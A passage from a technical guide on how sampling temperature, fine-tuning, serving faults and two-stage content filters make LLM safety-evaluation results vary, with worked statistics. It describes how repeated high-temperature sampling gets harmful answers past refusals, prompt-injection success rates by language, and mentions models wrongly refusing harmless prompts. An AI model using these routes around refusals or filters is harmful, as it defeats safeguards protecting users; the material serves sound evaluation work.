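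Howard, Su and colleagues (2026) measured the two effects separately in *Refusal-Gated Decoding*. They gave 2,650 prompts to seven models, first at temperature zero and then ten times at temperature 2.0. Of the prompts that the models refused at zero, 91.9% still drew a coherent refusal in a single sample at 2.0. With ten samples, between 14.5% and 38.2% of those prompts, depending on the model, drew at least one coherent answer that wasn't a refusal. Both results support the argument that a refusal at temperature zero doesn't guarantee a refusal under sampling.

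A temperature of 2.0 is much higher than most users would choose, so the effect at ordinary settings is likely to be smaller. About half the prompts in the full set were ones a model should answer. When a model had wrongly refused a harmless prompt at temperature zero, an answer under sampling was an improvement.

Repeating a request matters even at an ordinary temperature. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (Nguyen, Menon and colleagues, 2026) sent 50 harmful requests to Llama 2 7B 100 times each at a temperature of 0.8. Keyword matching counted at least one answer as unsafe for all 50 requests, while a model grader did so for only 25.

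Temperature seems to affect the consistency of verdicts more than the average attack success rate. *The Joint Effect of Quantization and Sampling Temperature on LLM Safety Alignment* (Prasad and Pal, 2026) tested nine models at six temperatures and collected about 322,000 answers. At temperature 1.0, the flip rate reached 53.0% for the most vulnerable models, even where the average success rate changed only modestly. A test at temperature zero could therefore give nearly the right average for such a model but misleading results for many individual prompts.

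The batch-invariant kernels from Thinking Machines, the target of much of Joshi and colleagues' criticism, make token scores repeatable without requiring a temperature of zero. An evaluator who runs the model can sample at the temperature that users get, with a fixed list of seeds, and reproduce every answer. That would satisfy the paper's main demand, distributional reproducibility, which means that repeated tests should find the same mix of outcomes even if individual answers differ. Joshi and colleagues also accept that identical outputs are essential for regression tests and scientific audits. So a team could reasonably use temperature zero to check whether an update changed anything, and sampled runs to estimate how often users will get a harmful answer.

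A provider could also change the product so that a test at temperature zero predicts its behavior better. Howard and colleagues propose starting each answer at temperature zero. If the text begins like a refusal and continues as one, the user gets that refusal. Otherwise, the software discards the text and samples a new answer. This method raised the share of refusals that remained refusals at temperature 2.0 from 91.9% to 98.3% and added 2.2% to 4.3% to the typical response time for other prompts.

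### Fine-tuned models

Developers often fine-tune a model, which means training it further on examples from their own field. This can weaken its refusals even if the examples are harmless. Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues found that it can also make safety test results less consistent (*Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, 2025).

They fine-tuned Llama-3.2-1B and Mistral-7B on two general-purpose question-and-answer datasets, neither of which contained safety-related questions. They trained each combination of model and dataset five times with different seeds and saved the model after each of five passes through the data. They tested the models on SORRY-Bench, a set of 440 unsafe requests, and scored harmfulness as the share of requests the model fulfilled.

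To measure repeatability, Fraser and colleagues tested the same models five times at temperature 0.7. Scores generally varied more for the fine-tuned models than for the originals. When asked for abuse aimed at Asian students, a fine-tuned Llama model criticized the user in one run and wrote the abuse in another. A single run could therefore produce an unusually high or low score.

The training seed also mattered. In the most extreme case, Llama models trained on the same data with the same settings scored from 0.73 to 0.82, a difference of about 40 requests. Random token draws are unlikely to explain all of this, since on 440 prompts they give a standard deviation of at most about 2 points. Much of the range probably reflects real differences between the models. Those differences matter to a company about to release one of the models, because the one that scored 0.82 may be less safe, and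 repeating the test won't bring its score down to 0.73. For a researcher who claims that one fine-tuning method is safer than another, the same differences are noise, and only training several models per method will average them out.

The fine-tuned Llama models were on average more harmful at temperature 0.7 than at zero, while Mistral showed no clear difference. The ranges for Llama overlapped so much that a team with only one trained model could have reached the opposite conclusion. Fraser and colleagues recommend testing safety at every setting that users can choose, including extreme ones. *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability* (2026) adds that conclusions about fine-tuning can change with the choice of benchmark and grader.

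The team also fine-tuned GPT-4o-mini through OpenAI's interface, and the model's harmfulness score fell instead of rising, probably because OpenAI applies its own safety measures. Partway through, OpenAI flagged the team's account for "Political Campaigning", almost certainly because ten SORRY-Bench prompts ask for political persuasion. In response, the researchers dropped those prompts and finished some of the tests with the remaining 430.

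Repeating the tests costs money, and a team with a fixed budget can test five models once each or one model five times. Fraser and colleagues ask reviewers to take this cost into account, but they argue that any claim that one model is safer than another needs some estimate of uncertainty, which a single run per model can't supply.

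## Server settings and serving faults that move scores

Repeating a test averages out the randomness in a model's sampling, but it doesn't correct for an unusual server setting shared by every repeat or a change the provider makes partway through. Either can move a score by several points even when the prompts and the model's name stay the same.

### Memory limits in a coding test

Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals*, a February 2026 post, gives the clearest measurement of how a server setting affects scores. It concerns Terminal-Bench 2.0, a test in which AI agents solve programming problems by typing commands into a computer. Each task runs in a container, a sealed-off environment with its own share of a machine's memory and processor time.

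Terminal-Bench specifies the resources for each task. Anthropic at first used that amount as both a guarantee and a hard limit, so the software killed any container that exceeded it, even for a moment. As many as 6% of tasks failed this way or through similar errors, most of them unrelated to the model's ability. Anthropic's scores also didn't match the official leaderboard, which uses a more lenient system. Anthropic then ran the same Claude model on the same tasks under six settings, from the exact specification to no limit at all.

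| Resources allowed | Tasks lost to infrastructure errors | Success rate compared with the strict limit |
|---|---|---|
| Exactly as specified | 5.8% | – |
| Three times the specification | 2.1% | About 2 points higher, within noise |
| No limit | 0.5% | 6 points higher |

The extra memory did more than prevent crashes. Tripling the resources removed most of the crashes but barely helped the score, because most of the agents that had crashed were not on the way to a correct solution. Removing the limit then cut errors by only another 1.6 points, while successes rose by almost 4. Even if every rescued task had succeeded, more than 2 points of that rise would have to come from tasks that hadn't been crashing. The first and last rows alone don't show this, because errors fell by 5.3 points between them and successes rose by 6, so preventing crashes could explain nearly all of the gain.

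In those tasks, the agents were using methods that need a lot of memory. One task involves fitting a Bayesian network, a type of statistical model. Some agents start by installing a large set of standard Python packages, which works under generous memory limits but runs out of memory under tight ones before the agent has written any of the solution. Other agents write the mathematics from scratch and need far less memory. The limit therefore affects whether the test rewards using little memory or being able to use heavy tools.

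Anthropic recommends giving each task a guaranteed amount of resources and a separate, higher limit, chosen so that scores at the two levels differ by no more than noise. For Terminal-Bench 2.0, a limit of three times the specification met this condition (p = 0.40). Smaller tests have more noise, so a team that ran only a few tasks could find almost any two levels equivalent.

The effect of memory depends on the test. On 227 problems from SWE-bench, another coding test, five times the memory raised the score by only 1.54 points. Run-to-run variation can also be as large as the effect of the server. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus collected 60,000 attempts at SWE-bench problems for *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* and found that scores varied by 2.2 to 6.0 points from run to run. One run at each memory setting would therefore not have been enough to establish Anthropic's 6-point difference.

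Anthropic studied coding, so any lesson for safety tests of agents is an inference. Suppose an agent would complete 30 of the 100 harmful tasks in a safety test. If 6% of containers crash at random and the script records each crash as "task not completed", the agent will complete about 28 and look nearly two points safer. A crash should have its own label, like the technical errors in the log described earlier. Choosing the limit is harder, but an attacker can rent a bigger machine, so a safety team has good reason to test with generous limits even if a coding benchmark would use tighter ones.

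Test developers have already changed their practice. Terminal-Bench (2026) revised 28 tasks in May, and the largest gains came where outdated components, mismatched resources or faulty specifications had caused the failures. Marten's *Terminal-Bench 4.0* says the person who wrote Anthropic's post devised that later version's method for calibrating resources. Sometimes the infrastructure prevents a task from running at all. Epoch AI's *Why benchmarking is hard* notes that OpenAI ran only 477 of the 500 problems in SWE-bench Verified when it tested its o3 and o4-mini models. The 23 missing problems are 4.6% of the set, enough to change a close ranking.

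### Three serving faults at once

In August 2025, some users complained that Claude's answers had gotten worse. Anthropic's *A Postmortem of Three Recent Issues* (2025) attributes the complaints to three separate faults in the serving stack that overlapped in time.

| Fault | Mechanism | Models affected | Share of requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misrouting | Ordinary requests went to servers configured for prompts of up to a million tokens | Sonnet 4 | 0.8% at first, 16% in the worst hour |
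| Corrupted output | A wrong setting on some servers gave a high probability to tokens that should have been rare | Opus 4.1, Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 | Not published |
| Faulty token selection | New code triggered a compiler bug that could drop the likeliest token | Haiku 3.5, and possibly Sonnet 4 and Opus 3 | Not published |

The misrouting began on August 5. On August 29, a routine change to how Anthropic spread traffic across its servers made it much worse, and it peaked on August 31. The share of requests misrouted also depended on where users got the model, and on Google's Vertex AI it was less than 0.0004%. Two evaluators testing "Sonnet 4" in the same week could therefore have had very different chances of reaching the wrong servers.

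Even a small overall share of misrouted requests can matter to one evaluator, because the routing was "sticky", meaning that after one request went to a wrong server, follow-up requests were likely to go there too. Anthropic didn't report whether any of the faults changed refusals. But if the wrong servers refused harmful prompts 10 percentage points less often, misrouting 0.8% of requests would lower the average refusal rate by 0.08 points, and misrouting 16% would lower it by 1.6 points. An evaluator whose whole test went to a wrong server would measure a rate 10 points too low.

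The other two faults acted directly on the choice of tokens. The corrupted output sometimes included Thai or Chinese characters in an answer to an English question, or obvious syntax errors in code. The compiler bug was harder to find. The software used a fast approximate method to narrow the choice to the most likely tokens before picking one, and that method could return completely wrong results, but only for some batch sizes and model configurations. The bug also appeared or disappeared depending on which operations ran before or after it and whether debugging tools were on, so the same prompt could work on one request and fail on the next.

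Anthropic normally checks its servers with benchmarks, safety evaluations and trial releases to small groups of users, and these missed all three faults. The company gives several reasons. Its evaluations were too noisy, and Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake, so a wrong token mid-answer may not change the score. Privacy rules limited engineers' access to the conversations users complained about. The faults also produced different symptoms at different rates on different platforms, so together they looked like random deterioration. When complaints rose sharply on August 29, nobody immediately connected them with that day's traffic change.

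Anthropic now runs quality evaluations continuously on the systems that serve its users. These should catch faults that don't exist on a separate test server, though a fault that affects 0.8% of requests will still be hard to see in an average score.

Outside evaluators learned about the problem late. Anthropic's public incident log, *Model output quality* (2025), did not list Opus 3 as affected until September 12, and the full explanation followed on September 17. Someone who tested Sonnet 4 in early August and published the same month would have had no warning. Checking the provider's incident log again some weeks after a test takes very little time.

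### Changes outside the model

A similar episode in spring 2026 didn't involve the model servers at all. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* describes three changes to its coding product and related tools:

- On March 4, Anthropic lowered the default reasoning effort from high to medium, and it reversed this on April 7.
- On March 26, it released a change meant to clear old reasoning once from sessions that had been idle for over an hour. A bug cleared it again on every later turn, until a fix on April 10.
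- On April 16, it added an instruction to keep answers short, which it removed on April 20.

Anthropic's evaluations didn't reproduce the problems at first. The instruction about length had passed several weeks of internal testing, and only a broader set of evaluations later showed a 3% drop on one test. Requests sent directly to the company's API were unaffected throughout. Two evaluators testing Opus 4.6, one through the API and the other through Claude Code, would therefore have used the same model under different conditions. Recording the version of Claude Code would have helped reveal the difference, since both evaluators would have recorded the same model name.

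### Hosted models set to be deterministic

Researchers measured how much hosted models vary before anyone had a good explanation for it. In *Non-Determinism of "Deterministic" LLM Settings*, Atil, Aykent and colleagues (2024) ran five models ten times each on eight multiple-choice tasks, with the temperature set to zero and the seed fixed. Accuracy on the same task still differed by up to 15 percentage points between the best and worst runs.

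Atil and colleagues also report a gap of up to 70% between a model's "best possible" and "worst possible" scores. For the best possible score, they counted a question as correct if the model got it right in any of the ten runs. For the worst possible score, they counted it as wrong if the model missed it even once. On college mathematics, one model's scores were 75% and 3%. No single run produced either score, but the model got most of the questions right in some runs and wrong in others.

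In multiple-choice tests, the chosen answer varied less between runs than the text around it. With a few worked examples in the prompt, GPT-4o chose the same answer in all ten runs on 99.6% of navigation questions but wrote identical text on only 46%. On college mathematics questions, it chose the same answer on 50% and wrote identical text on 0%. Longer responses tended to be less stable.

Atil and colleagues also ran one of the models, Llama-3-8B, on their own GPUs without the usual speed optimizations, and it gave the same results every time. This suggests that the variation came from the hosting rather than the model. The test couldn't identify the cause, because the local setup removed both the optimizations and the other users. The researchers suspected that servers were processing several users' requests together, which fits the batch effects described earlier. All five models are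 now old, and the tasks weren't about safety, so the percentages are weak evidence about refusal rates today.

A dozen companies may host the same open-weight model. Grayzel (2026), in *Cost-Effective Automated Judging of Natural-Language Mathematical Proofs*, used such models as graders through OpenRouter, a service that forwards each request to one of many hosts. Single graders' scores varied between runs with a standard deviation of about 2 points. Grayzel attributes part of this variation to ordinary sampling and suspects that the shifting pool of hosts caused some of the rest, but couldn't separate the two because the host wasn't fixed. Grayzel recommends choosing one host and recording which one answered.

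### One multilingual test in three countries

*Multilingual Joint Testing Exercise* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, January 2026) describes a test in which government safety institutes from Singapore, Japan, Australia and several other countries had a chance to measure the effect of the host directly. The institutes tested two open-weight models, Mistral Large and Gemma 2, in ten languages. The full English set had 699 prompts on privacy, crime, intellectual property and jailbreaks. Annotators judged whether each answer was acceptable, meaning safe and relevant, so an acceptable answer did not have to be a refusal.

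Singapore's institute ran the tests in all ten languages. It made three runs in English and two in Japanese and judged them "sufficiently consistent", but the published account has no figure for the differences and no rule for what counted as sufficient. The account also lists Mandarin among the languages checked in one place but not in another. The headline results come from a single run per language.

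Japan and Australia then ran the Japanese and Mandarin prompts with the same test settings but slightly different inference environments, with the stated aim of assessing how the environment affects results. Neither country's chapter gives a figure for that effect. The Japanese chapter compares languages. Prompt injections (instructions hidden in a prompt to override the original ones) succeeded against one model 63.7% of the time in Japanese and 26.3% in English, and against the other 33% of the time in Japanese and 23% in English. The Mandarin chapter compares the two models, the two languages and the annotators.

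The published figures are not enough to work out the servers' effect. If one model gave in to 63.7% of the Japanese injections, it resisted about 36%, while the main results put acceptable answers in this category at around 50% for at least one model in Japanese. However, the main results use human labels, and Japan graded its own run automatically, so the difference could come from the grading, the servers, the sampling or all three. A table of the prompts whose labels changed between Singapore's run and Japan's, with one grader for both, would have shown the servers' effect.

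Single runs are less of a problem for the largest differences between languages. With 699 prompts, random token draws would give a single run a standard deviation of at most 1.9 points, which occurs if the model has a one-half probability of answering each prompt acceptably. Gaps of 10 to 15 points from English are therefore unlikely to come from sampling, but the gap of about 1 point between French and English easily could. The Cantonese set had only 148 prompts, for which the same calculation gives at most 4.1 points. The calculation doesn't account for any fault or setting on Singapore's servers that affected one language's run. Vij and colleagues recommend several runs in every language in future.

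### What to log and how to order the runs

Evaluators can't control a provider's servers, but they can record what the servers return. These records matter more than they used to because much of what looks like model refusal now comes from the provider. In *CyberDualEval* (2026), a test of cybersecurity requests, provider filters and switches to a fallback model accounted for 5,586 of the 5,614 refusals (99.5%) recorded for closed models. *RefusalBench* (2026) tested prompts about biological research and found that nearly all of Anthropic's strict refusals carried the same reason code. It therefore treats them as a property of the route to the model rather than of the model's weights.

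Fallbacks can affect a large share of a test's trials. *Permission Denied* (2026) tested coding agents through a gateway that recorded which model served each request. In its tests of Claude Fable 5, another model wrote at least part of the output in 27.6% of 801 trials. The vendor reports 20.9% for the same benchmark.

Each log line should therefore include the time, the host, the model requested, the model that answered, the version of any product in between, and the full error code or stop reason. Error codes are especially important where a scoring rule treats missing answers as safe. *UniSAFE* (2026), a benchmark for models that handle both images and text, counts a request as a system-level refusal if it returns an error message or no output.

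The order of the runs matters too. Suppose a team tests whether a new system prompt makes a model refuse more often by running the old prompt on Monday and the new one on Tuesday, and the refusal rate rises by 4 points. The new prompt may have caused the rise, or the provider may have changed something overnight. If the team alternates between the two prompts throughout both days, a server change will affect both about equally, so the team can still compare them. Anthropic recommends running public coding tests at several times of day and on several days. It has noticed that pass rates vary with the time of day, probably because slower responses leave agents less time to finish, but it hasn't measured this formally.

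Interleaving protects a comparison only if the fault affects both systems being compared. The misrouting in August 2025 affected Sonnet 4 but not Opus 4.1, so a comparison of those two models would have been biased however carefully the evaluator interleaved the requests. If a faulty server lowers both refusal rates by 5 points, interleaving keeps the difference between them accurate but does not correct the rates themselves.

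### Control prompts

To notice such a shift, an evaluator can send a small, fixed set of control prompts at regular intervals and watch for changes in the responses. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, took this idea to its extreme. Their control prompt was the single letter "x", and they asked for only one token in reply. They ignored the token itself and recorded the log probabilities (the logarithms of the probabilities) that the service returned for the likeliest tokens. These fluctuate even when nothing has changed, so the method compares averages over two sets of requests:

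S = (1/n) Σ_i |a_i − b_i|

Here n is the number of different tokens, and a_i and b_i are the average log probabilities of token i in the first and second sets. To judge whether S is larger than chance would produce, the method shuffles the requests between the two sets many times and recalculates S each time. In tests on small open-weight models, it could detect a single step of fine-tuning. An hourly check would cost about $0.14 a year at GPT-4.1's prices, compared with $332 for repeatedly asking 100 multiple-choice questions.

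Chauvin and colleagues then monitored 189 versions of models from 10 providers every hour for more than four months. They identified 37 suspected changes, 34 of them in open-weight models, whose users might have expected the most stability. That is an average of 0.86 changes per endpoint per year, or roughly a 7% chance of a change during a month-long test. Rates differed widely between providers, with 2.2 changes per endpoint per year at one provider and none across the 19 OpenAI endpoints.

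No provider confirmed any of the changes. Two didn't reply, and two others said they couldn't share details. Some of the 37 may be false alarms, but the true number could also be higher, because the live monitoring ignored any S below 1.0. For example, if the chance that an answer opens with "Sorry" fell from 61% to 50% and the chance of "Mixing" rose from 37% to 45%, both log probabilities would move by about 0.2. With just these two tokens, S would be 0.2, so the monitoring would miss a shift that could turn many refusals into answers.

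Only 23% of the endpoints that Chauvin and colleagues could reach on OpenRouter return log probabilities. For the rest, *You've Changed* (2025) proposes collecting large samples of text from a fixed set of prompts at different times and comparing them statistically. Log probabilities and text samples can both show that something has changed, but not whether the provider updated the model or only its servers.

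The letter "x" is not enough as a control prompt for a guarded pipeline, because it is unlikely to come near a filter's threshold. A useful control set would include prompts that the input filter always blocks, prompts whose answers the output filter usually blocks, harmless prompts that should always get an answer, and borderline prompts that the model refuses about half the time. The borderline prompts are the most sensitive to small shifts in the model but also the noisiest. If an evaluator sends 20 of them five times each in every session, random sampling gives the refusal rate a standard deviation of up to 5 points, and the difference between two sessions has a standard deviation of up to 7 points. The evaluator could therefore distinguish a 20-point change from noise, but not a 5-point change.

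If the control results change, the log can help narrow down the cause. A new host or fallback model may explain the change. If the host and model are the same and only output blocks have increased, the evaluator should save the model's answers where possible and run the same text through the output filter again.

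## A pipeline with two filters, replayed stage by stage

To find out which part of a pipeline changed a verdict, an evaluator can save the text at each stage and rerun the stages one by one. In a constructed example, an evaluator sends 1,000 harmful prompts, once each, to a pipeline with two filters. The input filter is a small classifier that scores each prompt. The output filter is a language model that reasons about each answer before giving a verdict. The evaluator operates the pipeline and can save or change anything in it.

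### How a filter reaches its verdict

Kuamr, Birur and colleagues (2025), in *No Free Lunch With Guardrails*, describe the main designs. A threshold filter computes a risk score S(y) for a text y and compares it with a fixed limit τ:

pass y if S(y) ≤ τ, otherwise block it

Commercial filters from Microsoft, Amazon and OpenAI work this way, as do many small classifiers. Other filters give the text to a language model, which writes "accept" or "reject" and may be instructed to reason step by step first.

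A threshold filter makes no random draws, so its verdict on identical text can change only if something like a rounding error moves the score across the limit. If a filter computes its risk score the way a language model computes token probabilities and blocks text that scores above 0.50, the 3-point shift from the earlier rounding example could change its verdict on a text that scores 0.48, but not on one that scores 0.80.

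Few texts score that close to the limit. *When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?* (Na, 2026) presents ResponseGuard, a threshold filter that rescores an answer after every sentence and stops it once the score reaches the limit. It cut off 95.0% of harmful answers before they finished with a limit of 0.50, and 94.3% with a limit of 0.56. So only about 0.7% of the harmful answers had a highest score between the two limits. A test built around borderline prompts would probably have a larger share of answers in that range.

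The choice of limit also affects which texts are borderline. Microsoft sorts text into four severity levels (safe, low, medium and high) and lets customers choose whether blocking starts at low, medium or high. A text on the border between safe and low can pass on one run and be blocked on the next under the strictest setting, but under the loosest it passes with either rating.

Filters that write their verdict can flip on many more texts if they sample their tokens. If such a filter gives "reject" a probability of 30%, it will block the text in about three runs out of ten. A threshold filter with a score of 0.30 and a limit of 0.50 would pass the same text every time.

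A filter that reasons before it judges also samples its reasoning, so its verdict can change between runs. Na measured this on GuardReasoner-VL-3B, a rival to ResponseGuard that judges text and images. Na ran it five times on each case at a moderate temperature and compared the verdicts in pairs. Two runs disagreed on 2.5% of text cases and 7.8% of image cases.

Na takes these low rates as a sign that the reasoning mostly justifies a verdict the filter would have given anyway. An evaluator can use them to measure how noisy the filter is. If 200 saved text answers went through this filter twice, about five verdicts would differ. Na's earlier paper, *Do Safety Guardrails Need to Reason?* (2026), reports that resampling changed the verdict of a text-only reasoning filter on 5.08% of inputs, but that figure comes from a majority vote over several samples, so the two results aren't directly comparable.

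A reasoning filter's scores are a poor guide to whether its verdict will flip between runs. Na found that 99.8% of GuardReasoner-VL's verdict probabilities were practically zero or one. The reasoning written in each run almost fully determines that run's verdict, so the score can be extreme even when another run would give the opposite verdict. An evaluator who looked for scores near 0.50 would therefore miss most of the unstable texts. To find them, the evaluator would have to run the filter several times on each text.

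### One refusal rate from three stages

Let a be the share of prompts that the input filter blocks. Let m be the share of the remaining prompts that the model refuses, and b the share of the model's other answers that the output filter blocks. A prompt goes unanswered if the input filter blocks it, or if it gets past that filter and then meets a refusal or an output block. The refusal rate is therefore

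R = a + (1 − a)[m + (1 − m)b]

Suppose a is 0.30, m is 0.50 and b is 0.40. Of the 1,000 prompts, the input filter blocks 300 and the model refuses half of the other 700, which is 350. The output filter blocks 40% of the remaining 350 answers, which is 140. That makes 790 unanswered prompts, or a refusal rate of 0.79. It is quicker to calculate the share of prompts that get an answer, because a prompt has to pass all three stages:

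1 − R = (1 − a)(1 − m)(1 − b) = 0.70 × 0.50 × 0.60 = 0.21

Later stages catch some of what earlier ones let through, so the overall rate moves less than the rate at any one stage. If m falls by 10 points and nothing else changes, R falls by 4.2 points (0.70 × 0.60 × 10).

Sometimes the overall rate doesn't move at all. Suppose the team updates the model and runs the test again.

| Outcome | Before the update | After the update |
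|---|---|---|
| Input block | 300 | 300 |
| Model refusal | 350 | 280 |
| Output block | 140 | 210 |
| Answer | 210 | 210 |
| Refusal rate | 79% | 79% |

The model now refuses 40% of the prompts that reach it, down from 50%, and the output filter blocks 50% of the answers, up from 40%. The two changes cancel exactly, so an evaluator who recorded only the overall rate would conclude that the update had no effect on safety.

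The output filter may not have changed, even though it looks stricter in the second column. If the new model answers 70 prompts that the old one refused, and the filter blocks all 70 answers, b rises from 140/350 to 210/420. The pipeline now depends more on that filter. If the filter stopped working, the refusal rate would fall to 58%, whereas before the update it would have fallen to 65%.

### The replay

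The evaluator can find out what changed by replaying the test in four steps:

1. Save the text that enters and leaves every stage, along with each filter's score and version.
2. Run each filter several times on the saved text.
3. Run the model again with both filters logging their verdicts but not blocking anything.
4. Change one serving setting at a time, and repeat steps 2 and 3 after each change.

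In the example, the second step is enough to tell whether the output filter has changed. The evaluator takes the 350 answers that reached the filter before the update and runs them through it again. If it still blocks about 140 of them, the filter is as strict as before, and the new model must be writing more answers that the filter blocks. If it now blocks 175, the filter has changed.

Some commercial filters also allow this step. AWS's *Use the ApplyGuardrail API in your application* (2026) describes a way to run one of Amazon's filters on any text without calling a model. The evaluator marks the text as input or output and specifies the filter version. Normally the response lists only what the filter detected, but an option adds most of the checks that found nothing. AWS's *Use the InvokeGuardrailChecks API in your application* describes a newer interface that never blocks anything. It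 returns a score from 0 to 1 for each check and lets the developer set the threshold, so an evaluator can see how far a text is from any threshold.

The replay is only valid if the filter gets the text in the same form as in the original run. A filter that checks a streamed answer piece by piece might block an early fragment that would look harmless in the whole answer. Checking after every sentence also gives a ten-sentence answer ten chances to cross the limit. In Na's test, ResponseGuard interrupted 28.5% of harmless answers at a limit of 0.50. The evaluator should therefore save the pieces as well as the complete answer. The filter may also have checked only part of the conversation. According to AWS's *Include a guardrail with the Converse API*, developers can mark parts of the messages for checking, and the filter then ignores the rest.

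The third step shows what the model and the output filter would do with the 300 prompts that normally never get past the input filter. It also gives the evaluator every answer in full, including those the output filter would have withheld. Amazon's filters have a setting for this called detect mode. In an example from AWS's *Options for handling harmful content detected by Amazon Bedrock Guardrails*, a filter set to high strength detects violence with low confidence. It would normally block the text, but in detect mode it only records the detection. Microsoft has a similar setting, "annotate only", but customers need approval to use it. Because harmful answers get through in either mode, the evaluator should run this step on a test system users can't reach.

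In the fourth step, the evaluator looks for the cause in the serving stack. The evaluator might change the batch size, then the numerical precision, then the kernels, as in Kadadekar's removal test, returning to the original setting each time. If changing the batch size alters the model's answers but not the filters' verdicts on saved text, the effect comes from the model's side.

### How much of the variation comes from the filter

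Suppose one of the 1,000 prompts gets a different verdict almost every time. The input filter always passes it and the model always answers it, so only the output filter's verdict varies. The model writes a different answer each time, which could change the verdict, and the filter may also give different verdicts on the same answer.

To separate them, the evaluator saves ten answers to this prompt and runs each through the filter many times. The filter always blocks four of them, never blocks another four, and blocks the last two half the time. Let Y be 1 if the filter blocks and 0 if it doesn't, and let A be the answer it receives. The law of total variance divides the variance of Y into two parts:

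Var(Y) = Var(E[Y | A]) + E[Var(Y | A)]

The first part is the variance of block rates across answers. The second is the average variance of the filter's verdicts on a single answer. An outcome that is 1 with probability p and 0 otherwise has variance p(1 − p). The average block rate here is 0.50.

| Saved answers | Block rate p | Squared distance from 0.50 | Filter variance p(1 − p) |
|---|---|---|---|
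| 4 | 1.00 | 0.25 | 0 |
| 4 | 0 | 0.25 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.50 | 0 | 0.25 |
| Average of all ten | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.05 |

The total variance is 0.25. Filter noise accounts for 0.05 of it, or a fifth, and differences between the model's answers account for the other 0.20.

The same calculation converts published disagreement rates into filter variances. Two runs of a filter on the same input disagree with probability 2p(1 − p), which is twice the filter's variance. Na's disagreement rates of 2.5% for text and 7.8% for images therefore correspond to variances of 0.0125 and 0.039. The filter in this example has a variance of 0.05, four times that of the filter Na tested on text.

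A perfectly consistent filter could leave the total variance unchanged, even though the current filter's inconsistency accounts for a fifth of it. If the new filter always blocks one of the two borderline answers and always passes the other, it will block five of the ten answers every time and pass the other five. The average block rate is still 0.50 and the total variance is still 0.25, but all of the variance now comes from differences between answers. The pipeline's verdicts on this prompt would be as unpredictable as before. The evaluator would still benefit, because a saved answer would always get the same verdict and a disputed block would be easy to reproduce.

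The law also shows what an evaluator can't learn from single runs. Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026) used it in *Brittlebench* to study how rewording a question affects whether a model answers correctly. They found that rewording could account for up to half of a model's variance. They treat this figure as an upper limit because they ran each version of a question only once, so they couldn't separate the effect of the wording from ordinary randomness. Similarly, an evaluator who runs the filter only once on each answer will see five blocks and five passes, but can't tell how many would change in a second run.

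### Correcting for small samples

The calculation above treats the ten block rates as exact. In practice, the evaluator estimates them from a limited number of replays, which makes the filter look slightly more consistent than it is. If r is the number of replays per answer and p̂ the observed block rate, the corrected filter variance for one answer is

p̂(1 − p̂) × r / (r − 1)

With 20 replays per answer and the same observed rates, the average filter variance rises from 0.050 to 0.053. The variance between answers needs two corrections. First, the evaluator divides the sum of squared distances by nine instead of ten, because the ten answers are a sample of what the model could write. This gives 0.222. The evaluator then subtracts the filter noise left in the ten averages, 0.053/20, which leaves 0.220. With only one replay per answer, r − 1 is zero, so the filter variance can't be calculated.

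These corrections are small compared with the uncertainty from having so few answers. Another ten answers might include no borderline ones, or five. Twenty replays are also weak evidence that an answer is always blocked, because a filter that blocks it 95% of the time has a 36% chance of blocking it in all 20.

More replays can't make up for a small number of answers. If the evaluator replays ten answers 20 times each, the average block rate has a standard deviation of about 14 points, because only adding answers reduces the effect of the 0.20 variance between them. Filtering 200 new answers once each gives the same number of verdicts, but the standard deviation is only 3.5 points. Replays are the right way to measure the filter's noise, but new answers give a better estimate of how often the pipeline blocks.

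### A second serving setting

Now suppose the evaluator changes the numerical precision of the serving stack and repeats the test on this prompt. The average block rate is now 0.70 instead of 0.50. If half of all runs use each setting, the overall average is 0.60 and the total variance is 0.60 × 0.40 = 0.24. Each setting's average is 0.10 away from the overall average, so the difference between settings contributes a variance of 0.10² = 0.01, or about 4% of the total.

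The setting shifts the average verdict by 20 percentage points, yet it would rank last, well behind filter noise, if the evaluator ordered causes by their share of the variance. Its share is small because it is calculated for single verdicts, which are always 0 or 1 and vary a lot under either setting. Averaging reduces that variation but leaves the shift unchanged. With 100 new answers per setting, the random part of the variance falls from 0.23 to 0.0023, while the part from the setting stays at 0.01 and now makes up 81% of the variance between averages. The evaluator should therefore report the effect of a setting as a difference in percentage points, and use shares of variance only to compare sources of random noise.

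The evaluator still doesn't know whether the new precision affected the model or the filter. To find out, they can run both sets of saved answers through the filter under both settings. If the filter blocks about 50% of the old answers and 70% of the new ones under either setting, the model is writing different answers. If it blocks 50% of both sets under the old setting and 70% of both under the new one, the filter has become stricter.

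### When one stage affects another

The formula for R is always correct if a, m and b come from the same run, but it can fail badly if the evaluator changes one and assumes the others stay the same.

Suppose the input filter fails and passes everything. With a at zero and the old values of m and b, the formula gives a refusal rate of 0.50 + 0.50 × 0.40 = 70%. This is probably too low, because the 300 prompts that the input filter used to block are probably the most blatant ones, and the model may refuse nearly all of them. If it refuses 285, and the output filter blocks 12 of the other 15 answers, only three more prompts get an answer. The refusal rate then falls from 79% to 78.7%, a change too small to notice. In that case, the input filter adds almost nothing to the overall rate on this test. It might still matter against an attack that gets past the model, so the stages should be tested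 on jailbreaks as well as on plain requests.

Changing one setting at a time can also miss a fault that appears only when two settings change together. Suppose the output filter takes two seconds to check an answer and has a time limit of five seconds. The team allows longer answers, which take four seconds to check, and the filter still works. It also works when the team keeps the shorter answers and cuts the limit to three seconds. With both changes, the filter fails on every long answer because the check takes longer than the limit. The evaluator would find this fault only by testing all four combinations of answer length and time limit. Ten settings with two values each have more than a thousand combinations, so it makes sense to start with pairs that share a resource, such as time or memory.

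Slow filters make such failures more likely. In Na's measurements on a single GPU, the reasoning filter took about 10 seconds per verdict and ResponseGuard took 68 milliseconds.

### Block signals and filter failures

With a real system, the evaluator has to infer from the provider's signals which stage stopped a prompt. The table shows these signals for four interfaces.

| Interface | Blocked prompt | Blocked answer |
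|---|---|---|
| Microsoft's Azure OpenAI | Code 400 | Code 200, finish reason "content_filter" |
| Google's Interactions | Code 400 | Code 400 |
| Google's generateContent | A block reason in the prompt feedback | Finish reason "SAFETY" |
| Anthropic's Claude API | Code 200, stop reason "refusal", no output | Code 200, stop reason "refusal", possibly after some output |

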